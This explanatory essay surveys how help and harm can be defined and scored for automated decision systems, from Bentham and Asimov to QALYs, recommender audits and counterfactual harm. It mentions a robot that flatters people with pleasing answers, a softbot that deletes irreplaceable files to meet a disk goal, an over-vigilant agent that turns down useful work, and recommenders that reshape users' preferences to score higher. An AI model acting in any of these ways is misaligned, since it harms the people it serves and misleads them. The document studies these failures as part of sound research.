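# Defining and measuring help and harm for automated decision systems

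## What a definition must settle before a machine can score help and harm

Automated decision systems are computer programs that choose or recommend actions that affect people. Examples include a hospital program that suggests a drug dose, the software that steers a driverless car, the ranking system that fills a video feed, and a chatbot that answers a question about chest pain. Their designers usually want them to help people and to avoid harming them. To build either aim into software, or to check afterwards whether the software met it, someone has to turn "help" and "harm" into a score, meaning a number or at least a ranking for how good or bad an action was for the people it affected. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many such scores, but they disagree, sometimes about what harm is and sometimes only about how to detect it.

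### Vocabulary

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life or situation goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as health and friendship. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the person who gets it, however that number is obtained.

Suppose a clinic program decides whether to recommend a new migraine drug, and its designers give a patient's next month a utility from 0 to 10. A month without the drug has a utility of 6. With the drug, nine patients in ten have a month with a utility of 8, and the tenth reacts badly and has a month with a utility of 3. The drug's expected value is the sum of each utility multiplied by its probability, or 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. This is higher than 6, so a program that chooses by expected value recommends the drug.

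Now suppose that one patient, Maria, takes the drug and reacts badly, so her month is worth only 3. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person had the action been different, and for Maria it is a month worth 6. If that month is the baseline (what we compare an action with to judge whether it helped or harmed), the drug lowered her utility by 3 points. Nobody observes the counterfactual month, so calculating its value requires a causal model, a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others and what changes when someone sets one of them by hand. Three variables are enough here: whether the patient takes the drug, whether she is sensitive to it, and her utility. We can infer from Maria's utility of 3 that she is sensitive. If we then set the drug to "not taken" and keep her sensitivity the same, the equations give a utility of 6.

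A clinical trial instead measures the average effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between people who receive one option and comparable people who receive another. Here it is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 points. The average effect would also be 1.5 if every patient gained exactly 1.5 points, so the clinic cannot tell from the average alone how many patients like Maria the drug hurt. If the clinic has no way to rate anybody's month, it will probably use a proxy, something easy to record that stands in for welfare, such as whether the patient renews the prescription.

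### What makes a definition operational

A definition is operational when it fixes a procedure that returns a score. The idea goes back to the American physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had created before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to establish new measures as he went. In 1927 he declared a concept to be "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Psychologists adopted the idea. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he defined it as "time since last feeding" because he needed something he could control in an experiment.

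Bridgman's slogan fails as a theory of meaning. If a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, nobody can ask whether a harm score measures harm well, because the answer is yes by definition. But a rat that ate an hour ago may still be hungry, and we can only say so if "hunger" means more than the time since its last meal. Bridgman later admitted that his statement, out of context, was "obviously going too far". The next generation of psychologists kept using operational definitions, but as provisional tools, and asked separately how well a measure tracks the concept it is named after, a property called construct validity.

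For an automated system, the procedure must also use only information that the system or its auditor can obtain. "An act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been" is a respectable definition, but it contains no procedure, and any procedure for it would need facts about what would have happened without the act. "Count the days a patient spends in hospital in the month after treatment, and subtract the mean for untreated patients of the same age and diagnosis" is operational, but it is open to obvious objections. For example, it ignores the misery of a patient who spends the month at home.

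Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, divide measurement into four levels adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could detect. Measurement instruments are procedures such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and measurements are their results. Their example is text that demeans social groups. They narrow it to certain groups and linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Annotators then count the patterns in each output, and the counts are added to give a score. A critic who thinks the list should include common slurs is disputing the definition, while a complaint that the annotators miscounted concerns the instrument. If designers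 skip the explicit definition, raters have to improvise one. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, describes two benchmarks whose crowdworkers had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, understandings.

### Asimov's law and Bentham's list

The best-known rule against harm by machines, Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, leaves harm as a background concept. It forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Asimov, a science-fiction writer, worked out the Three Laws in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell; the second and third require obedience to orders and self-preservation. He drew plots from the gaps in the laws, and *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) examines the stories as trials of an engineering design. Much of the trouble it finds lies in the words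 "injury", "harm" and "human". One mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it gives people the answers they want to hear instead of the correct ones. Another, Robbie, snatches the child Gloria from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. This is a small injury, and Robbie can act only by ranking it below the alternative. The First Law includes neither a ranking of harms nor their probabilities, although, as Clarke notes, a robot in these stories often cannot act at all without some risk to a human.

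Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and founder of utilitarianism, had got a good deal further a century and a half earlier. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he published in 1789, lists seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, or nearness in time
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind follows
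- purity, the chance that the opposite kind does not follow
- extent, the number of people affected

He also gives a procedure in which one starts with a single person, adds up the pleasures that the act produces at first and later, and subtracts the pains. One then repeats this for everyone else concerned and takes the balance. He did not expect anyone to do all this before every moral judgement, only to keep it in mind.

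Bentham gives no unit of intensity and no rate at which intensity trades against duration. He defends his method by observing that people already value land this way, by how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. However, the intensity of the pleasures that land may bring "is never thought of", because it depends on what each owner will do with the place. His example therefore omits the quantity the calculus most needs. Anyone who wants to apply the calculus numerically has to choose the numbers. For example, lecture notes on the calculus from MIT OpenCourseWare (2008) give an hour's massage an intensity of 8 out of 10 and divide its expected value by a factor for delay, a form of discount that the lecturer adopts "for the sake of argument".

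### Conditions in place of harm: Weld and Etzioni

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, treated Asimov's law as a programming problem. In their example, a user tells a softbot (a software robot that carries out commands on a computer) to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files.

They considered giving the program a utility function but decided against it. A program with utilities has to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan, and they wanted a program that could stop at the first acceptable one. They therefore replaced harm with conditions on the state of the world. The constraint dont-disturb(C) takes a logical sentence C, and a plan satisfies it if every instance of C that is true when the command arrives is also true after each step of the plan.

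For the disk, C could be "file f is on tape, or f still exists". Suppose the program considers deleting paper.tex. It first works out that the deletion would make C false if paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible responses. It may go ahead if the damaging effect was already true at the start, or if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances and it can prevent them. It may also remove the conflict by other means, or refuse the step and look for another way to free space. Here the file exists at the start and deletion always destroys it, so the program must either copy the file to tape first or refuse.

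A weaker constraint, restore(C), applies only to the state at the end of the plan, so the agent may uncompress a file as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a restore constraint.

This definition is fully operational, because the program can check a step in reasonable time given a list of conditions and a description of the disk. But the definition doesn't mention people. Only whoever wrote the list knows how deleting a file could harm someone. The verdict is also all-or-nothing, so a plan that destroys one protected file fails just as a plan that destroys ten thousand does.

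Weld and Etzioni compare each later state with the state at the time of the command, so the agent need not protect a private file that anyone could already read. They also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and is the only cause of change. The baseline depends on the second assumption, because if nothing else causes change, the state at the time of the command is the same as the state that would have existed without the agent. Illness can make the two differ, since a patient may end the week sicker than she began it and still be better off than she would have been without treatment.

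They mostly left the clause about inaction alone. They suggested that one could extend the constraints to what other agents do, but the program does not know what its users are trying to achieve and might clear away work still in progress. It might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They conjectured that users would find such vigilance "extremely annoying".

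### Pleasure by multiplication: Jeremy

A decade later Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen went back to Bentham. Their 2005 program, Jeremy, recommends the action with the highest total net pleasure, where

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

and the sum runs over everyone the action affects. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a version with simpler input that leaves duration out. For each action the user names the people it affects and picks a level of pleasure for each, from very pleasurable (2) through neutral (0) to very displeasurable (−2). The user also picks a likelihood: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2).

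Suppose a hospital ward's scheduling program has to decide whether Ana's family may stay past visiting hours while Ben, in the next bed, tries to sleep. Here is the sum with invented entries, first without duration and then with it.

| Action | Person | Pleasure | Likelihood | Hours | Without duration | With duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the visit go on | Ana | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
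| | Ben | −1 | 0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| | Total | | | | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| End the visit | Ana | −1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| | Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| | Total | | | | −0.3 | 2.2 |

Without duration the visit goes on, by 1.1 to −0.3. Once six hours of Ben's next day count, it ends, by 2.2 to −1.4.

The user supplied everything except the arithmetic: the list of actions, the list of people (which omits the family and the night nurse), and every figure for pleasure, likelihood and time. Each likelihood depends on a judgement about what the action will cause. Anderson and colleagues claim only that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it calculates strictly and impartially. Work on the missing input remains tentative. Oesterheld (2018), in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-Being in Physicalist World Models*, starts from how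 far a being believes its preferences are fulfilled, and grants that this probably does not capture the whole notion of hedonic well-being.

The position of zero on the pleasure scale also matters. If the user rates Ben's tired day −2 and his rested day 0, instead of −1 and 1, the totals with duration become −4.4 and −0.8. Ending the visit still scores higher by the same margin of 3.6, but Ben's benefit from ending it falls from 3 points to 0. A program can pick the best action from the differences between actions alone, but it needs a baseline to count anyone's gain or loss.

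The simplified scale is also very coarse. An unlikely death can score no worse than −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so one other person's mild, somewhat likely pleasure (0.5) outweighs it. Anderson and colleagues had a broader reason for giving up the theory. It could permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. Their next system, MedEthEx, advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. It gives separate scores for avoiding harm, providing benefit and respecting the patient's autonomy, and from four training cases it learned a principle that covered all 18 possible cases. Its scores are comparative, so −2 for benefit means that the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly.

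### The choices every definition makes

Weld and Etzioni and the makers of Jeremy had to settle the same six matters, and they settled most of them in opposite ways.

| Choice | Weld and Etzioni's constraints | Jeremy |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Nobody's directly; the author of the constraints decides what to protect | Everyone the user lists, equally |
| How to measure it | True-or-false conditions on the world | The user's estimate of pleasure, on five levels |
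| What to compare the action with | The state of the world when the command arrives | A neutral zero, and the other actions the user enters |
| Over what period | Every step of the plan, or only its end | The duration the user enters; none in the simplified version |
| How to attribute effects to the action | By assumption, the agent causes all change | The user judges what the action would bring about |
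| How to combine effects across people | No trade-offs; one violation of dont-disturb rules out a plan | Addition, so one person's gain can cancel another's loss |

These choices constrain one another. Measuring over a longer period captures more of what matters to a person, but it also brings in more causes other than the action. Ben's bad day, for example, may be due as much to his medication as to Ana's visitors. Adding scores across people requires Ana's 2 and Ben's 2 to represent the same amount of welfare, and the user's entries in Jeremy don't establish this.

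## Choosing a measure of welfare

Users of Jeremy, the program that adds up pleasures, entered levels of pleasure because its makers had adopted Bentham's view of what makes a life go well. A designer with a different view would ask for different numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of such views into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites Derek Parfit for this division. None of these theories has its own measuring instrument, but some instruments fit a given theory more closely than others.

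### Three theories and the instruments closest to them

Hedonism holds that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, where these include all pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The closest measure is the momentary mood report. In experience sampling, for example, people rate how they feel when their phone prompts them at random times. Researchers ask in the moment because people remember the length of an experience badly. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and in another trial for 60 seconds plus 30 more in which the water became slightly less cold. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. A sum of momentary ratings would rank that trial as worse, because it contains all the pain of the short trial plus more.

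A person can also feel good because she is mistaken. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* mentions a woman whose happiness depends on the false belief that her husband adores her. She would report excellent moods, so anyone who thinks her life is going badly has to reject hedonism.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. What she wants has to happen, but she need not feel anything when it does. The measures closest to this theory are her choices, from which economists infer what she prefers (her revealed preference), and her willingness to pay, which is the most money she would give up to get something. A related measure, willingness to accept, is the least money she would take to go without it. These amounts share a unit, but they depend on how much money people have. A rich patient may offer $200 to be rid of a headache, while a poor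 patient in the same pain can offer only $5. Choices also reflect mistakes. Someone who unknowingly drinks from a poisoned glass did not want poison, so many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed.

According to objective-list theories, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The closest measures are indices of how much of each good a person has. Health indices cover one item on the list. Capability indices, such as the ICECAP-A questionnaire, record how far a person says she is able to have stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Somebody has to choose what goes on the list, and a person who doesn't care about an item can reasonably ask why it counts towards her welfare.

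Life satisfaction, probably the most common measure in surveys, does not fit neatly under any of the three. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues that Parfit's division leaves out theories on which well-being is a relation between a person and her own life, such as satisfaction or endorsement. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues instead that life-satisfaction theories are the same as a "global" desire theory. On either view, a person's answer records her judgement about her life, which can be favourable even in the middle of a miserable week.

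### How QALYs, DALYs and life-satisfaction scores work

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as being dead. To set the weights, researchers first need a way to describe health. The EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. With five levels for each, it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 health states.

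Researchers then ask members of the public to value some of these states, often with a time trade-off. A respondent compares ten years in the state with a shorter life in full health. If she finds 8.5 healthy years just as good, the state's weight is 8.5 / 10 = 0.85. A treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces 0.2 × 5 = 1 QALY. The questionnaire supplies an objective list with health as its only entry, and the weights come from the preferences of people who mostly have to imagine the illness.

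A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures loss, so a lower total is better. Each year a person loses by dying early counts as one DALY, and each year she lives with a condition counts as a fraction of one, given by the condition's disability weight. The weight ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Suppose a woman lives for ten years with a condition that has a weight of 0.2 and then dies 18 years before the standard age used in the calculation. Her loss is 10 × 0.2 + 18 = 20 DALYs. Since 2010 the Global Burden of Disease project, which compiles the best-known DALY figures, has derived its weights mainly by describing two people and asking respondents which of them is healthier. The weights therefore represent loss of health, which may differ from loss of welfare.

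Life-satisfaction scores are a much simpler measure of welfare. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". A WELLBY is one point on this scale for one person for one year. In 2021, the UK Treasury accepted it as a unit for judging policies.

These instruments can rank the same options differently. Suppose Ruth has trouble walking and is depressed, and a clinic's program must offer her either physiotherapy or psychotherapy. Each would remove one of her problems for two years. In this invented example, the public's trade-offs give a loss of 0.15 for the walking trouble and 0.10 for the depression. Surveys of patients like Ruth suggest that physiotherapy would raise her life satisfaction by 0.2 points and psychotherapy by 0.8.

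| | Physiotherapy | Psychotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Health weight gained | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| QALYs over two years | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Life-satisfaction points gained | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| WELLBYs over two years | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A program that maximises QALYs picks physiotherapy, and one that maximises WELLBYs picks psychotherapy. This pattern is realistic, since Dolan and Metcalfe (2012) found in *Valuing Health* that depression and anxiety count for more, relative to physical problems, when people report on their own lives than when they make trade-offs between imagined health states. A healthy person imagining difficulty walking probably thinks of little else, while someone who has the problem spends much of the day thinking about other things.

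### Comparing one person with another

To add Ruth's gain to another patient's, the clinic has to assume that a point means the same for both. The economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could show this. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he accepted that we can observe whether a person prefers one thing to another. But in his view, if Ana says she gets more satisfaction from $10 than Ben does, and Ben says the opposite, no observation can settle who is right. People make such comparisons, but Robbins thought they were value judgements and did not belong in economics as a science.

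John Harsanyi replied in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He argued that if two people have the same injury, wince in the same way and ask equally urgently for painkillers, we have no reason to suppose that one secretly suffers ten times as much. Scientists reject such unsupported hypotheses everywhere else. Where people's tastes differ, Harsanyi proposed that we imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and try to learn how upbringing and biology produce such differences.

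Harsanyi answers the claim that comparisons are meaningless, but his argument doesn't show how to convert between Ana's 2 and Ben's 2, so in practice designers choose a conversion. The QALY counts a year in full health as 1 for everybody in order to treat people equally, not because they have been found to enjoy being healthy equally. Even when the units match, the designer still has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

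### Whether the steps on a scale are equal

The same difficulty arises within a single scale. Averaging answers from 0 to 10 assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Suppose three users of one video feed all answer 6, and three users of a second feed answer 3, 5 and 8. The first feed has the higher average, 6 compared with about 5.3. But we know only that a higher answer means more satisfaction. If answers of 3, 5, 6 and 8 correspond to true levels of 3, 3.5, 4 and 10, the second feed has the higher average, 5.5 compared with 4.

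In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed how general this problem is. Two people who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are, so a group that gives mostly higher answers may still be less happy on average. Only very strong conditions rule this out, and real data almost never meet them. Using transformations of the happiness scale that they considered plausible, Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in all nine of the prominent research areas they re-examined.

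One response is to compare medians, because stretching the scale cannot change their order. In the example the medians are 6 and 5, so the first feed still ranks higher. However, comparing medians detects harm poorly, because the unhappiest user of the second feed could fall from 3 to 0 without changing the median.

In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed people over time in Germany, Britain and Australia. They found that people were more likely to leave a job, partner or neighbourhood the less satisfied they were with it, and that the relationship was roughly linear. This makes it look unlikely that the steps on a satisfaction scale differ greatly in size. But it supports equal steps only if the tendency to leave is proportional to dissatisfaction, which nobody has measured independently. A designer can at least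 check whether a conclusion still holds when the steps are moderately unequal.

### Adaptation to bad conditions

People who become ill or disabled often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) followed people in a British survey and estimated that they regain about half of the life satisfaction they lose after a moderate disability, and about a third after a severe one. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objects to relying on such ratings because someone with few opportunities may learn to want little and be content with it. A program that relies on her reports will rate her need for help as low.

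How much this undermines the reports depends on what has changed. If Ruth feels better because she has found new things to enjoy, a hedonist should accept her higher rating. If she has only started to use the scale differently, so that she now calls a 7 what she used to call a 5, the rating is misleading. Researchers can test for this by asking people to rate the same short descriptions of fictional lives and comparing their ratings. But if Ruth has given up hopes she had good reason to keep, only a theory with some objective content can treat that as a loss in itself.

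Asking healthy people instead of patients to rate a condition is still a choice, and it affects how valuable a treatment looks. Suppose the public gives life on dialysis a weight of 0.5 and patients give it 0.8. Curing a patient who would otherwise spend ten years on dialysis gains 5 QALYs with the public's weight but only 2 with the patients' weight. Keeping a dialysis patient alive for ten years gains 5 QALYs with the public's weight but 8 with the patients' weight. The patients' higher weight makes a cure look less valuable and survival on dialysis look more valuable.

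### What behaviour reveals about welfare

Recommender systems seldom use people's own reports of their well-being. They record engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time, and give higher rankings to items they predict will get more of it. This serves users' welfare only if people mostly engage with what is good for them.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, compared willingness to accept with reported well-being. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money each would need to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. The median answer was $100 and the mean $180. They then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61% who had asked for less than $102 to deactivate. Those who deactivated reported slightly higher well-being than the control group, by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures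 how much scores typically vary between people), even though the amounts people had asked for implied that losing Facebook would leave them substantially worse off.

The prices may still be right. The people who deactivated Facebook knew less about the news, and someone may want to stay informed even if it makes her no happier. A desire theorist could therefore use the price to measure welfare, while a hedonist could use mood. But after four weeks away, people used Facebook less and asked for less money to give it up again, which suggests that some of the original price reflected habit or a mistaken forecast. We also can't use the experiment to judge the effect on users who asked for $102 or more, who may well get more out of Facebook.

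In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how a platform could go wrong even if it cared only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away. In the model, a user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side, and her utility is the deliberate side's utility.

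The user looks at one item after another. While she is interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she remains interested with probability q. With probability p, however, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next one whether or not she is still interested. She therefore spends an average of 1/(1 − q) items on what she wants, and then another p/(1 − p) items that give her nothing and cost her W each:

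expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, she stays away. The results below are for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance p that an item pulls the user on | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

As the pull increases, sessions double in length while utility falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. A platform that measures only session length would think it was improving until she left. Sessions can also grow because the content holds her interest for longer. With p = 0 and q = 5/6, the average session has 6 items and a utility of 6. So a session of 6 items may have a utility of 6 or 4, and the platform cannot tell which from its length.

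The model assumes that the deliberate side is right about what is good for the user. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which also separates an item's value from how tempting it is, doesn't specify whether that value is stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else. In both models, an item can be both tempting and valuable, so a designer can't fix the problem by removing every tempting item.

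In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023 to find out how far engagement differs from what users say they want. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants, who had not first seen the tweets in their feeds, went through them in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one and how it made them feel.

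Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones overall, but 0.18 lower when the tweets were political. The engagement ranking also made readers angrier (by 0.27) and happier (by 0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users wanted overall and a misleading one for political tweets, where anger probably prompts many of the replies and retweets. The audit covered only two weeks and users rated each tweet separately, so the results cannot show how a year of either feed would affect them.

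Some evidence also supports ranking by behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings raised consumer surplus substantially compared with a standard bestseller list, although some users gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what she pays. Economists infer that worth from her choices, so the result is strong evidence only where choices are a good guide to welfare, which is probably safer to assume of someone buying a table than of someone scrolling late at night.

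### Ranking by what people say they want

If users' behaviour is a misleading guide to their welfare, a system could ask them what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring about twenty tweets for each user 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the user wanted more like them, and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed made readers happier and less angry than the engagement feed did. However, giving people what they ask for can still harm their understanding of one another. The new feed contained less partisan content almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common.

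Asking people what they want also takes effort, and they find it hard to describe. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people write a description of their ideal feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about cases they had overlooked, while the others revised their descriptions alone with similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% were neutral. Revising alone produced no clear improvement. People's first descriptions of what they want are therefore a rough measure of their preferences.

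Other researchers ask users about their values instead of about individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a language model to label posts with 19 values, such as achievement and caring, and re-ranked people's Twitter feeds according to the values each user chose. In 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the engagement order (the average rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 young adults who wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable posts build feeds for an imaginary person. The participants considered these feeds better than an engagement-ranked one. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because it excluded the four people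 who didn't have it.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, distinguish stated preferences from reflective ones, which people form over time as they consider their goals and what they have been watching. Their browser extension shows YouTube Shorts users occasional questions while they watch and adjusts the feed to match the answers. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, users wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in the adjusted feeds, compared with 20.3% in the feeds of people who had to start any changes themselves. The trial was very small, and it measured whether the feed matched people's preferences but not whether they were better off.

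The largest recent experiment measured well-being but did not rank posts by users' own preferences. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives that promoted constructive posts, content that appeals to both political sides, or reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported somewhat more negative experiences. Showing people content that researchers consider better may therefore not make them happier, at least when only their desktop feeds change.

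### Systems that change the preferences by which people judge them

A feed or a chatbot may change what a person wants, but all these methods treat preferences as something the system can find out and then satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones.

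Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If the system adds up how Bob rates each action at the time, two showings total 0, three total 100 and ten total 800. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have much the same objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment.

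Using Bob's initial preferences instead would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one. He does and hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still relies on his initial preferences.

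Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on improving her preferences, and can still influence her badly |
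| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves the development of her preferences alone | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | The one the designer considers correct | The designer has to defend the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every one she could come to have | May permit only doing nothing |

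Ratings that people give a chatbot's answer after reading it are close to the final objective, since the answer may already have changed their minds.

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under all the preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because his original self rejects any conspiracy theories and his converted self wants them all the time. The designer must also specify what doing nothing would be, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. A video feed has to show its users something, so it may have no obvious equivalent of doing nothing.

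## Choosing what the action is compared with

A measure of welfare puts a number on how well a person is doing. Helping and harming are changes in that number, so a designer also needs a baseline to measure the change from. For Maria, who reacted badly to the migraine drug, the baseline was the month she would have had without it. Philosophers usually start from this kind of comparison. It works well in ordinary cases but gives strange results in some others, and people disagree about how to fix it.

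### The counterfactual comparative account

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the act not happened. It benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off without it.

Comparing an action's outcome with what would have happened without the action separates its effect from other causes. Suppose a patient's utility falls from 6 to 4 during treatment because of her illness, but would have fallen to 2 without the treatment. A before-and-after comparison makes the treatment look harmful, while the counterfactual comparison shows a benefit of 2 points. It also covers harm to people who are doing well. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, mention a thief who harms a lottery winner by stealing half the winnings, even though the winner is still rich.

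*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) found that the overwhelming majority of articles on harm by algorithms never define harm. The few that do mostly follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who described harm as a setback to a person's interests and compared the person's position with the one they would otherwise have been in.

Anyone who adopts the account still has to decide whether to report a net figure. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) distinguishes harming someone overall from harming her in some respect. A vaccination that prevents flu but causes a sore arm benefits her overall and harms her in one respect, and a net score alone would not show that harm.

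### Where the account goes wrong

De Villiers-Botha (2017) reports in *Harm* that the philosopher Ben Bradley thinks the counterfactual account is the most plausible one available but fatally flawed. Bradley ends up proposing that we drop the concept of harm. In his best-known counterexample, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him had he still been alive. Without the heart attack, Batman would have died at practically the same moment, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

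Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an outcome before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One houses refugees, and the other houses rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell which is which, and it bombs the refugees. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the drone did not harm them.

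The account also treats a failure to benefit someone as a harm. In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. If he had not kept them, he would have given them to Robin, who would have been better off. The account therefore implies that Batman harmed Robin, which sounds wrong because Robin had no claim to the clubs.

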